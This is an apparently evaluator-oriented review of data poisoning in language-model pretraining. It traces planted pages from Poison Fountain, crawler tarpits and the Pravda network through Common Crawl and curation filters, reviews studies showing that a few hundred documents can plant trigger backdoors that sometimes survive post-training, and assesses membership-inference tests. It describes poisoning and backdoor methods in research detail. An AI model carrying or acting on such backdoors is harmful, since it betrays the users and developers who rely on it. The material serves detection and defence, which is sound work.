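Sometimes the evaluator knows a claim but not where it appeared. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a searchable collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive, which goes back to August 2016. Searching it for a distinctive phrase from one planted article could turn up copies on other sites. The archive's crawler finds articles through feeds and sitemaps (files that list a site's pages for crawlers), so the archive is less likely to include outlets that have neither.

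For every suspect page, the evaluator should save the original file, its address, the capture time and a hash, along with the last clean version. The clean version is a useful comparison because it usually has the same subject and layout as the planted one. Saving the text as different tools extract it also helps, because the same page can become different training texts. FineWeb, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, extracts text with Trafilatura, while C4 takes text from the whole page. A test for exact wording could fail just because the evaluator used the wrong extraction.

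### Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, provides the clearest evidence that deliberately false text has reached a public archive. It covers two kinds of tool that people use against AI crawlers. Poison Fountain is a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can set their servers to forward a crawler's requests to it, so that the crawler receives false content. A crawler tarpit is an endless maze of generated pages, meant mainly to waste a crawler's time. One tarpit, Nepenthes, generates its text with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to what tended to follow the previous words in some sample text. The resulting sentences sound normal for a few words at a time but make no sense as a whole.

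The researchers collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit and kept the eight that users had disclosed as serving generated content. Three of these account for all the captures from the first half of 2026:

| Address | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |

Almost all of the 564 documents are tarpit nonsense. Only 14, all from Poison Fountain, come from a tool meant mainly to teach models false things. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses, so the counts are little evidence of how many other websites use the tools. The researchers also checked one independent copy of Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it.

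Three annotators read 322 documents that the researchers had collected directly from the Poison Fountain service and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or code with broken logic, in 68% of them. The researchers then ran the full collection through copies of four public curation pipelines. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of coding models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code that the annotators had checked, 66.5% was defective before filtering, and 65.2% of what passed was defective. The filters test the form of code, not whether it works. But StarCoder2's developers took code from public repositories, not web pages, so this result matters only if someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to a repository, which at least one tool already does automatically.

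Results for Poison Fountain's ordinary text varied much more. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8%, the FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0%, and the pipeline for DCLM-baseline, another open corpus, kept 0.1%. The C4 and FineWeb pipelines kept a smaller share of raw Common Crawl pages (15.3% and 8.7%), mainly because only 28.1% of those pages were in English.

Page format strongly affected whether FineWeb's pipeline kept tarpit pages. It kept 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's tarpit but only 3.0% of those from Nepenthes. It also kept 91.9% of the pages in the researchers' own version of the blogger's tarpit, but only 16.4% after they removed the full stop at the end of each paragraph. An evaluator can't tell from a page's content alone whether the pipeline was likely to keep it.

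The researchers also checked whether any of this text had reached FineWeb, a finished corpus. FineWeb's developers had used crawls up to June 2025, so only Nepenthes pages could be in it. Common Crawl had captured 53 of these pages in four crawls during 2025, including 36 in two of the crawls. The researchers searched the FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one of the 36 pages, with a timestamp that matched the archived capture to the second. At a survival rate of 3.0%, about one of the 36 pages should remain.

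The study didn't train a model on the text, and one page of nonsense in a corpus this size is very unlikely to matter. The method is more useful than the number, because a match between an archived capture and a released corpus shows that the page survived curation. If a developer says it trained on FineWeb, a match there is much better evidence that the page was in the training data than a capture in Common Crawl.

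### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a harder case because its operators publish on many sites and in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model from the Latvian company Tilde, cites a French government investigation that exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024. It also cites later estimates that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Investigators suspect that the sites are meant mainly for language models, since they seem to make little effort to attract human readers.

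There doesn't seem to be a peer-reviewed count of the network's pages in Common Crawl. The best available figures are from DFRLab, which found only 37 pages from the English-language site in the whole archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site had been publishing since 2023, and its sitemap showed it adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was collecting them. DFRLab attributes the jump to the crawler, which probably began to give the domain higher priority. The site also made collection easier by listing all its pages in the sitemap.

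Even if one snapshot the size of the June 2026 one contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up about 0.002% of it. DFRLab argues that such a concentration will "almost certainly skew" answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is possible, especially for small countries or events that few other sites cover, but we can't tell from a count of archived pages.

A careless domain list can produce a much larger estimate. *The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against 306 domains and reported nearly 2 million matches for 2024. But "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and ordinary newspapers use it in their names, including Ukrainska Pravda in Ukraine and Pravda in Slovakia. About two thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and thousands dated from 2013, a decade before the English site that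 DFRLab studied. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% as hardcore propaganda, and much of the rest was probably normal journalism.

He also found that matches were fifteen times as common in the high-quality part of NVIDIA's Nemotron training dataset as in the low-quality part. He takes this as a failure of the quality filter, but a working filter would produce roughly the same result if many of the pages came from real newspapers. An evaluator can start from a list such as the dashboard in DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*, but should read a sample from every domain before treating its pages as planted.

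For comparison, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, found by matching the corpus against an established database of outlets. So listing pages by source can work on a very large scale, and a lot of government messaging survives curation. But most state media publish for human readers, and an article from one of them isn't poison just because a government paid for it.

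### Archived pages that no model trained on

Some developers block whole sites. Tilde, for example, removed the Pravda network's domains before training because they were under EU sanctions. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, language model developers had not filtered training data for propaganda in this way before, as far as Tilde knew. An evaluator who found Pravda pages in the right snapshots would therefore be wrong to conclude that Tilde's model had trained on them.

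Some archived pages contain no text for a model to learn from. DFRLab looked up websites from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media stories, and found many of the sites in Common Crawl. But the articles loaded only in a browser, so the copies DFRLab checked were empty. Common Crawl did capture the full text of press releases on some of the same domains.

DFRLab also tested a Russian site called Reliable Russian News, which had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl by the end of 2023. Researchers gave the Llama base model the beginnings of articles from the site, and it didn't reproduce the rest. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in the model's training data. The conclusion is true, but this test is weak evidence for it, because a model can train on a text without being able to repeat it.

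### Planted pages missing from the list

The opposite error, omitting a planted page that the developer did collect, is just as likely. If the developer ran its own crawler, it may have collected a planted page that no public archive has. Licensed data is even harder to check. In the EU summary, developers only have to state whether they licensed data commercially and of what type, such as text or images, so an evaluator may not learn who supplied it.

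Public disclosures also give a very incomplete list of domains. The CISPA researchers looked up two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, and found 4,353 distinct documents of generated text from them in Common Crawl. These made up 88.5% of all the tool output the researchers found in the archive. They left these documents out of their main count because nobody had mentioned the two sites in the Reddit posts they searched, so someone relying on those posts alone would have missed most of the text. The developers of these tools had publicised them, but an attacker who wanted to change a model's behaviour would have good reason not to disclose anything.

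Planted claims can also spread to sites that nobody would think to list as suspect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* reports that roughly 900 other websites, including major news outlets, linked to Pravda articles within a year. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda domains missed most of the marked results, because many were on mainstream sites.

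Checking the content of pages works better than checking their domains, but not well enough to use without human review. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tried had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean flagging every propaganda page and nothing else. Weaker models tended to flag pages that merely discussed a narrative. On a crawl of two billion pages, even a small rate of such mistakes would leave the evaluator with millions of wrongly flagged pages to read, so content checks make more sense after domain records or edit histories have shortened the list.

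## What survives filtering and what it leaves in the model

An evaluator needs a list of suspect pages and a rough estimate of how likely each page is to have been used in training and how large a trace it would leave in the model. A test that finds nothing means little if the pages were probably filtered out or would have left only a faint trace.

### The odds for a public comment

An attacker can put text on a site without owning it, since many sites let visitors comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

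P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if the attacker can add text to it. The text counts as captured if it is still there after a crawler stores the page and an extraction tool converts it to plain text. The last factor is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Each factor applies only to pages that passed the previous step, so the factors can be multiplied.

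The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words per pair, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, the open corpus for OLMo 3.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
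|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes as English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass about 5.5% of pages, so the estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker would skip pages without comments, which raises the chance to 0.719 × 0.055, or about one in 25.

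Even that may overstate the attacker's chances. In the researchers' breakdown by platform, which covers a much larger set of pages than the main sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some of the attacker's comments, and an archived page doesn't show how strict they are.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The two percentages aren't really comparable, because the first is a share of raw pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. An attacker would also have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section to reach 0.13%. The figure is more useful as the odds that a single attempt succeeds.

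The researchers also tried a deduplication filter, which made no difference. This is unsurprising because their sample came from one snapshot, but a real corpus combines many. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers' filtering rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and that deduplication then removed three quarters of those. The developers kept the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-identical pages, so the last capture before the cutoff matters most in a corpus like this one. If a moderator deletes a planted comment and the crawler returns, the clean copy may replace the planted one. The same rule helps an attacker who buys an expired domain and changes only a sentence on each page, because the altered copy is newer.

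### Advertisements

Advertising networks also let outsiders place content on other people's sites, but HalfLife concludes that this content has almost no chance of entering Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl doesn't run a page's scripts, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would have filled.

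A crawler that runs scripts would capture hardly any more text written by advertisers. The researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser, and 75.9% of the ad units were separate frames whose content the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's suggested topics and stray code, not anything an advertiser wrote.

An evaluator can therefore disregard automatically placed advertisements as a possible source of poisoned data, but not sponsored articles. The study excluded sponsored articles because a publisher has to approve them, yet they can appear in the page like any other article.

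### Pages the attacker owns

For someone who buys an expired domain, the first factor becomes 1, since the owner can write anything. Text extraction should also be less of an obstacle, because extraction tools try to keep a page's main text, and the planted text can now be the main text. But the crawler may never visit the site. HalfLife doesn't account for that risk, because it starts from pages already in Common Crawl.

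The filters probably make the biggest difference. Dolma 3's filters apply to a page as a whole, so a short comment barely affects whether the page passes. When Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, the survival rate didn't improve significantly. A page's owner, however, controls all of its text and can test drafts against public filters until one passes. Writing in English also avoids most of the loss at the language filter. Without that filter, the rates for comment pages imply a survival rate of about 14% (0.288 × 0.471), and a careful attacker could presumably do better.

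Nobody seems to have tracked attacker-owned pages all the way from filtering to their effect on the model. The closest evidence is *Anti-AI in the Wild*, in which between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's ordinary text survived filtering, depending on the pipeline. The DCLM-baseline pipeline kept crawler tarpit pages more often than raw crawl pages only because 99.6% of the tarpit pages passed its language check, compared with 24.3% of the raw pages.

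Poisoning can even make a document more likely to pass a filter. The CISPA researchers tested examples from two known attacks, TrojanPuzzle and SUDO, and found that a widely used set of filtering rules accepted the poisoned versions more often than the clean ones. The attacks had lengthened short documents or replaced a brief refusal with a fluent answer.

Pipelines also filter some subjects differently from others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers sorted web pages by subject before filtering them. They calculated that the usual rules would remove 80–88% of the text on code, maths and science pages, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. For code, they let a rule remove a page only if its quality score was also low, and for maths they used no quality classifier. A planted maths page might therefore get into this model's training data but be filtered out if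 the developers had applied the usual rules to every subject.

### Rewritten pages

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted several kinds in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while gibberish after a trigger survived in only 1.2%. For examples that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer's content survived in 70.0% but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of those backdoors would have lost what was supposed to activate them.

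A model can learn a planted claim from a paraphrase without training on the archived sentence, so exact wording is less useful to the evaluator.

### How many documents it takes

Early experiments set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, which is far more than most attackers could plant. Their simplest attack, which made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

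If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount as well. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

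Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a rise from 20 to 220 would mean the loss rose from about 3.0 to 5.4.

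All the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents passed that mark easily, with increases above 200 by the end of training. None of the models with 100 did. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
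| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about as well even though the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20. A second experiment found the same pattern for a different behaviour. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

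It isn't clear how far this extends. DeepSeek V4-Flash's training corpus has 32 trillion tokens, over 120 times more than the largest corpus in the study, and 250 such documents would make up about 0.0000013% of it. The study also tested whether models could be taught to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and to measure. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code.

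The result is also about documents in the training data, not pages on the web. Graf and colleagues combine the two and estimate that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 comments through. At their own rate of 0.13%, it would take about 190,000 pages, or some 6,300 if the attacker skips pages without comments. But a 37-word comment has perhaps 50 tokens, not 1,680, and nobody has shown that 250 comments that short are enough. The owner of a page has no such limit on length, and as Anthropic points out, someone who could guarantee that one page gets in could make it bigger.

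### Memorised wording

Planted text can leave three kinds of trace in a model: memorised wording, a shifted preference and a triggered behaviour. If the model has memorised the wording, its loss on the planted text is unusually low or, if the trace is stronger, it can reproduce the text.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how many copies this takes. The researchers trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model with extra texts in its data and one clean model without them. An outside evaluator doesn't have that clean model to compare against. The extra texts included book passages, invented biographies and test questions. The researchers chose at random how many times each would appear, from 0 to 256, so a difference in loss can't come from some texts being easier than others.

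For the larger model with 500 billion tokens, these are the AUCs when one uses nothing but the loss to tell inserted texts from similar texts that the researchers had left out:

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the training data contains only one copy of a text, the test is barely better than guessing. This limits an evaluator, because deduplication tends to leave one copy of a page, and a planted page may have appeared in only one snapshot anyway. Text that the attacker repeated across dozens of otherwise different pages is a much better target for the test.

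It takes more copies of a passage to make a model repeat it from memory than to lower the model's loss on it. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the loss significantly, but word-for-word recall only began to show at 16.

Other things being equal, the trace was weaker in the larger corpus and stronger in the larger model. It also depended on when the copies appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues put them all in the first quarter, the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no sign of having memorised them. Memorisation was stronger with all the copies in the last quarter than with the copies spread evenly. A missing trace could therefore just mean that the page appeared early in training.

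The effect of corpus size seems to conflict with the finding by Souly and colleagues that extra clean text made little difference. This may be partly because their models grew along with the data. Larger models need fewer copies, which could offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of data independently of model size only for their two smallest sizes, and only by a factor of four. Their poison also consisted of hundreds of documents that all teach one strange association, rather than a passage that appears a few times.

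This matters for small models trained on very large corpora. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 in Souly and colleagues' main runs. Poisoning such a model might take more than 250 documents.

A model can also learn a text's content without its wording. Wei and colleagues trained further models on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply personal details. Given only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model did so more accurately than the one trained on exact copies, at least when there were many copies. But training on paraphrased test questions didn't help the model answer the originals. An attacker who varies the wording might therefore plant a fact more effectively while leaving less for a loss test to find, but this seems to depend on the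 kind of text.

### A shifted preference

A planted opinion may not be tied to any particular sentence. To measure this kind of trace, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text plus short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 exchanges for each pair of names, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. In clean models, the answer favouring the attacker's choice had the higher probability 52–55% of the time.

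At 0.1% poison, this rose by 19 to 21 points in base models of every size. At lower rates the smaller models shifted less. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant much less poison for a small model. If one converts the percentages to tokens, the results line up:

| Poison tokens | Model | Share of training data | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
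| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 |

The shift follows the amount of poison rather than its share of the training data, and levels off after a few million tokens. This is expected from Souly and colleagues' results, although the behaviour here is subtler. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and the poison was very repetitive. It consisted of only 40 exchanges of roughly 50 tokens each, so even at the 520,000 tokens in the third row, the model was trained on each exchange about 260 times.

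Post-training removed most of the effect. After Graf and colleagues tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples, the 65-million-parameter model that had trained on 0.1% poison kept about 40% of its shift (7.4 points out of 18.6). The versions with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15% (0.9 and 2.6 points). The two largest models kept essentially nothing when the poison had no labels such as "User" or "Q" to mark it as a conversation, and a real comment usually wouldn't have them. The test used 20 exchanges per pair of names, so a shift of a point or two is hard to tell from noise.

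Larger models don't always lose the preference. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences and false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas, and found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The difference might be because their poison imitated chat transcripts or because they used different post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that dispositions models learned from pretraining text about AI lasted through post-training.

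A released base model is especially useful to an evaluator. An evaluator who has only the assistant might hope to bring back a hidden preference with further training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code didn't do this, and the models mostly kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training.

### A triggered behaviour

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, some models still produced gibberish after post-training for every test prompt that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models. A trigger that made models repeat their hidden instructions also survived post-training. Another, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed to do so, although it often made their answers incoherent.

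Other studies also found that post-training can disable a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the trigger almost stopped working. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) added the poison during supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean training on pairs of better and worse answers, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), then deactivated it.

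*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found, by contrast, that a backdoor can survive clean post-training in models that carry out command-line tasks. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. With the more effective of two poison designs, the backdoor survived in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. DPO barely changed it, and reinforcement learning sometimes weakened it slightly.

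The studies may disagree because post-training mainly removes behaviour that its examples directly oppose. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so it opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply. The German questions with English answers were similarly close to the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove. Ordinary post-training has no examples that oppose an unusual command after an unusual string. This explanation is only a guess, and the studies also differ in ways such as model size and the amount of poison. An attacker with a few hundred pages couldn't come close to 0.1% of a modern corpus.

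*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also gives a reason to test the finished assistant as well as the base model. The trigger rarely worked before fine-tuning because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format the attack was designed for. The backdoor appeared only after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, so an evaluator who looked only at the base model would probably have missed it.

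Guessing roughly the right trigger may not be enough. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia so that it switched to German when given a trigger phrase. Right after the poisoning, a similar-looking phrase sometimes caused the switch too. A short period of clean training almost entirely stopped this, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly.

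## Testing whether a suspect page was trained on

An evaluator with a list of suspect pages has the exact wording of each one and may also have an earlier clean version. Membership inference uses that wording to test whether the developer trained the model on a page. Most of the methods come from privacy researchers, who call them attacks. They call a text a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not.

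The simplest method, the loss test, flags a page if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This would often flag boilerplate the model never trained on, so most later tests try to correct for how predictable a text is.

### Correcting for predictable text

One correction uses a reference model. If M(x) is the suspect model's loss on text x and R(x) is the reference model's loss, then

score(x) = M(x) − R(x).

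Suppose a cookie notice has a loss of 1.2 under both models, while a planted article has a loss of 2.3 under the suspect model and 2.6 under the reference model. The loss test would flag the notice first. Subtracting the reference model's loss gives corrected scores of 0 for the notice and −0.3 for the article, so the article looks more suspicious.

Min-K% doesn't need a second model. It averages over only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities:

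Min-K%(x) = −(1/m) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ],

where p₁ to pₘ are those lowest probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model considers very unlikely, and training on the text makes them less so. Take the continuation "leaves at 9 pm" from the ferry example, with k = 50. The score covers only "9" and "leaves", and comes to 2.30. For the model trained on the timetable it is 1.26. The gap between the two models is twice as large as with the ordinary loss, because the score leaves out the two easy tokens.

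Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, carried out an early large test of these methods. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, is public and comes with a separate test set that the developers didn't train on, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from the same sources. For the largest model and text from Wikipedia, the AUCs were:

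| Test | Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | The loss itself | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | Loss minus the reference model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | Average over the least probable tokens | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Compression | Loss divided by the text's compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbours | Loss minus the average loss on slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

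When the non-members come from the same period as the members, none of the tests does much better than guessing. Of the seven kinds of text in the study, only GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6. The better results in the last column most likely come from the articles' dates. The members were in Wikipedia before March 2020 and the non-members date from August 2023 onwards, so a test can do well just by distinguishing old articles from new ones.

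Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Developers train on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it about once, which leaves little trace of any one document. Non-members also share a lot of wording with members. In the average Wikipedia non-member, about a third of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When the researchers kept only non-members with little overlap, the AUC of the same loss test rose from 0.516 to 0.666 because the comparison was easier.

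The reference model was the most useful correction but the hardest to get right. The researchers tried several, and most worked badly, as did a combination of all of them. A likely reason is that different developers' training data overlaps.

### The likelihood-ratio test

These results left open whether the tests were too crude or the traces too faint. A much stronger test, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, replaces the single reference model with many. The researcher trains some reference models with the text and others without it, records each model's loss on the text, and fits a normal curve to each group. If ℓ is the suspect model's loss, the score is

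Λ(x) = pᵢₙ(ℓ) / pₒᵤₜ(ℓ),

the height of the "trained with" curve at ℓ divided by the height of the "trained without" curve. Suppose the models trained with a page have an average loss of 2.40 on it, those trained without it have an average of 2.50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the suspect model's loss is 2.42, the ratio is about 3.3 in favour of training. At 2.45 it is exactly 1 and the test is uninformative.

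Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on parts of the C4 corpus to see how well this works. They used 128 reference models in each attack, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. They trained each model once through its data, with 20 tokens per parameter:

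| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 |

LiRA therefore did better than chance, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under these conditions. The researchers expected roughly equal results at every size and can't fully explain the variation. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Longer texts and texts that came late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

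Hayes and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting. That setting was favorable, because they knew the training recipe and the pool of text each training set came from. An outside evaluator knows neither, and training 128 copies of DeepSeek V4-Flash would mean processing about 4 quadrillion tokens. A variant that uses only models trained without the page needs half as many copies, but the evaluator doesn't have even one such model. A rival method works better than LiRA with 4 to 16 reference models, but it reached an AUC of only 0.643 with four.

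Even a very high LiRA score is only modest evidence that a model was trained on a text. The researchers tested the 140-million-parameter model on a pool of about 14 million texts, half of which were in its training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, only 713 were. A score in that range therefore raised the odds from even to about 2.5 to 1. If just 1% of the pages on an evaluator's list were in the training data, evidence of the same strength would raise the probability for a given page from 1% to about 2.4%.

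Many individual results were also unstable. LiRA's chance of correctly identifying a typical text as a member was close to 50%, and changing only the random order of the training data could flip the outcome.

### Differences in date and style

To measure a test's error rates, one needs texts that are known to be in or out of the training data. When the data is secret, researchers have usually taken well-known texts from before the training cutoff as members and texts published afterwards as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They built classifiers that see only the texts and never query the model, then compared them with the best published attacks on eight benchmarks. The blind classifiers won on all eight. Three of them were:

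| Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on events, before 2017 and after 2023 | True positives at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Passages from older books and from books published since 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints from February 2023 and from March 2023 | True positives at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

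The methods were simple. On the Wikipedia benchmark, checking only the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The 94.7% came from a classifier that counts words and ignores their order. Even a one-month gap left some differences. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so its name hardly appears in preprints from February.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *SoK*, a review of the field, from word counts on six datasets that more than ten papers had used to evaluate their methods. The published attacks may detect more than dates, but we can't tell from their scores, because a blind classifier succeeds too.

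This problem is especially serious with planted pages because they are newer than the text they replaced, push particular subjects, and often come from a single author or a language model. Machine-written text tends to be easy for other models to predict, whether or not they trained on it. If an evaluator compared a propaganda network's articles with ordinary news and got an AUC of 0.9, the model might only be giving different probabilities to two styles of writing.

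A sensible precaution is to first train a blind classifier on the evaluator's own two groups of pages. If it can tell them apart, a difference in loss between the groups is weak evidence that the model was trained on the suspect pages. A classifier that fails to separate them is reassuring but not conclusive, because Das and colleagues found that groups that look alike on average can still contain outliers that are easy to recognise.

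### No clean model to measure false positives

Better comparison pages still wouldn't give the evaluator a trustworthy false positive rate, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. The rate that matters is the chance that the test would flag this particular page if the developer had trained the same model without it:

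false positive rate = P(test flags x | the developer trained without x)

Measuring that would require training the model again without the page, preferably many times. Testing other pages on the existing model does not measure the same thing. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain page would have an unusually low loss on it by chance, but no model would have a low loss on any of the comparison pages. Testing the comparison pages would then give a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for this page is 50%.

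The example is artificial, but it shows why a clean result on comparison pages can't establish whether the suspect page was trained on. Picking comparison pages from just before and just after the training cutoff makes the two groups more alike, but the stated cutoff may be inaccurate. The developer may also have crawled the site long before the cutoff, in which case the pages from just before it aren't in the training data either.

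Zhang, Das and colleagues focus on evidence that would convince a judge, but they accept membership inference as a way to shorten a list that someone then checks by other means. This is probably its best use for an evaluator with thousands of suspect pages.

### Training the model to reconstruct a page

The tests so far only read probabilities from the model. With the weights, an evaluator can also train the model further and see what comes back. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, a preprint from February 2026, do this with reinforcement learning:

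1. Split each candidate text into an opening and a continuation.
2. Have the model write several continuations of the opening.
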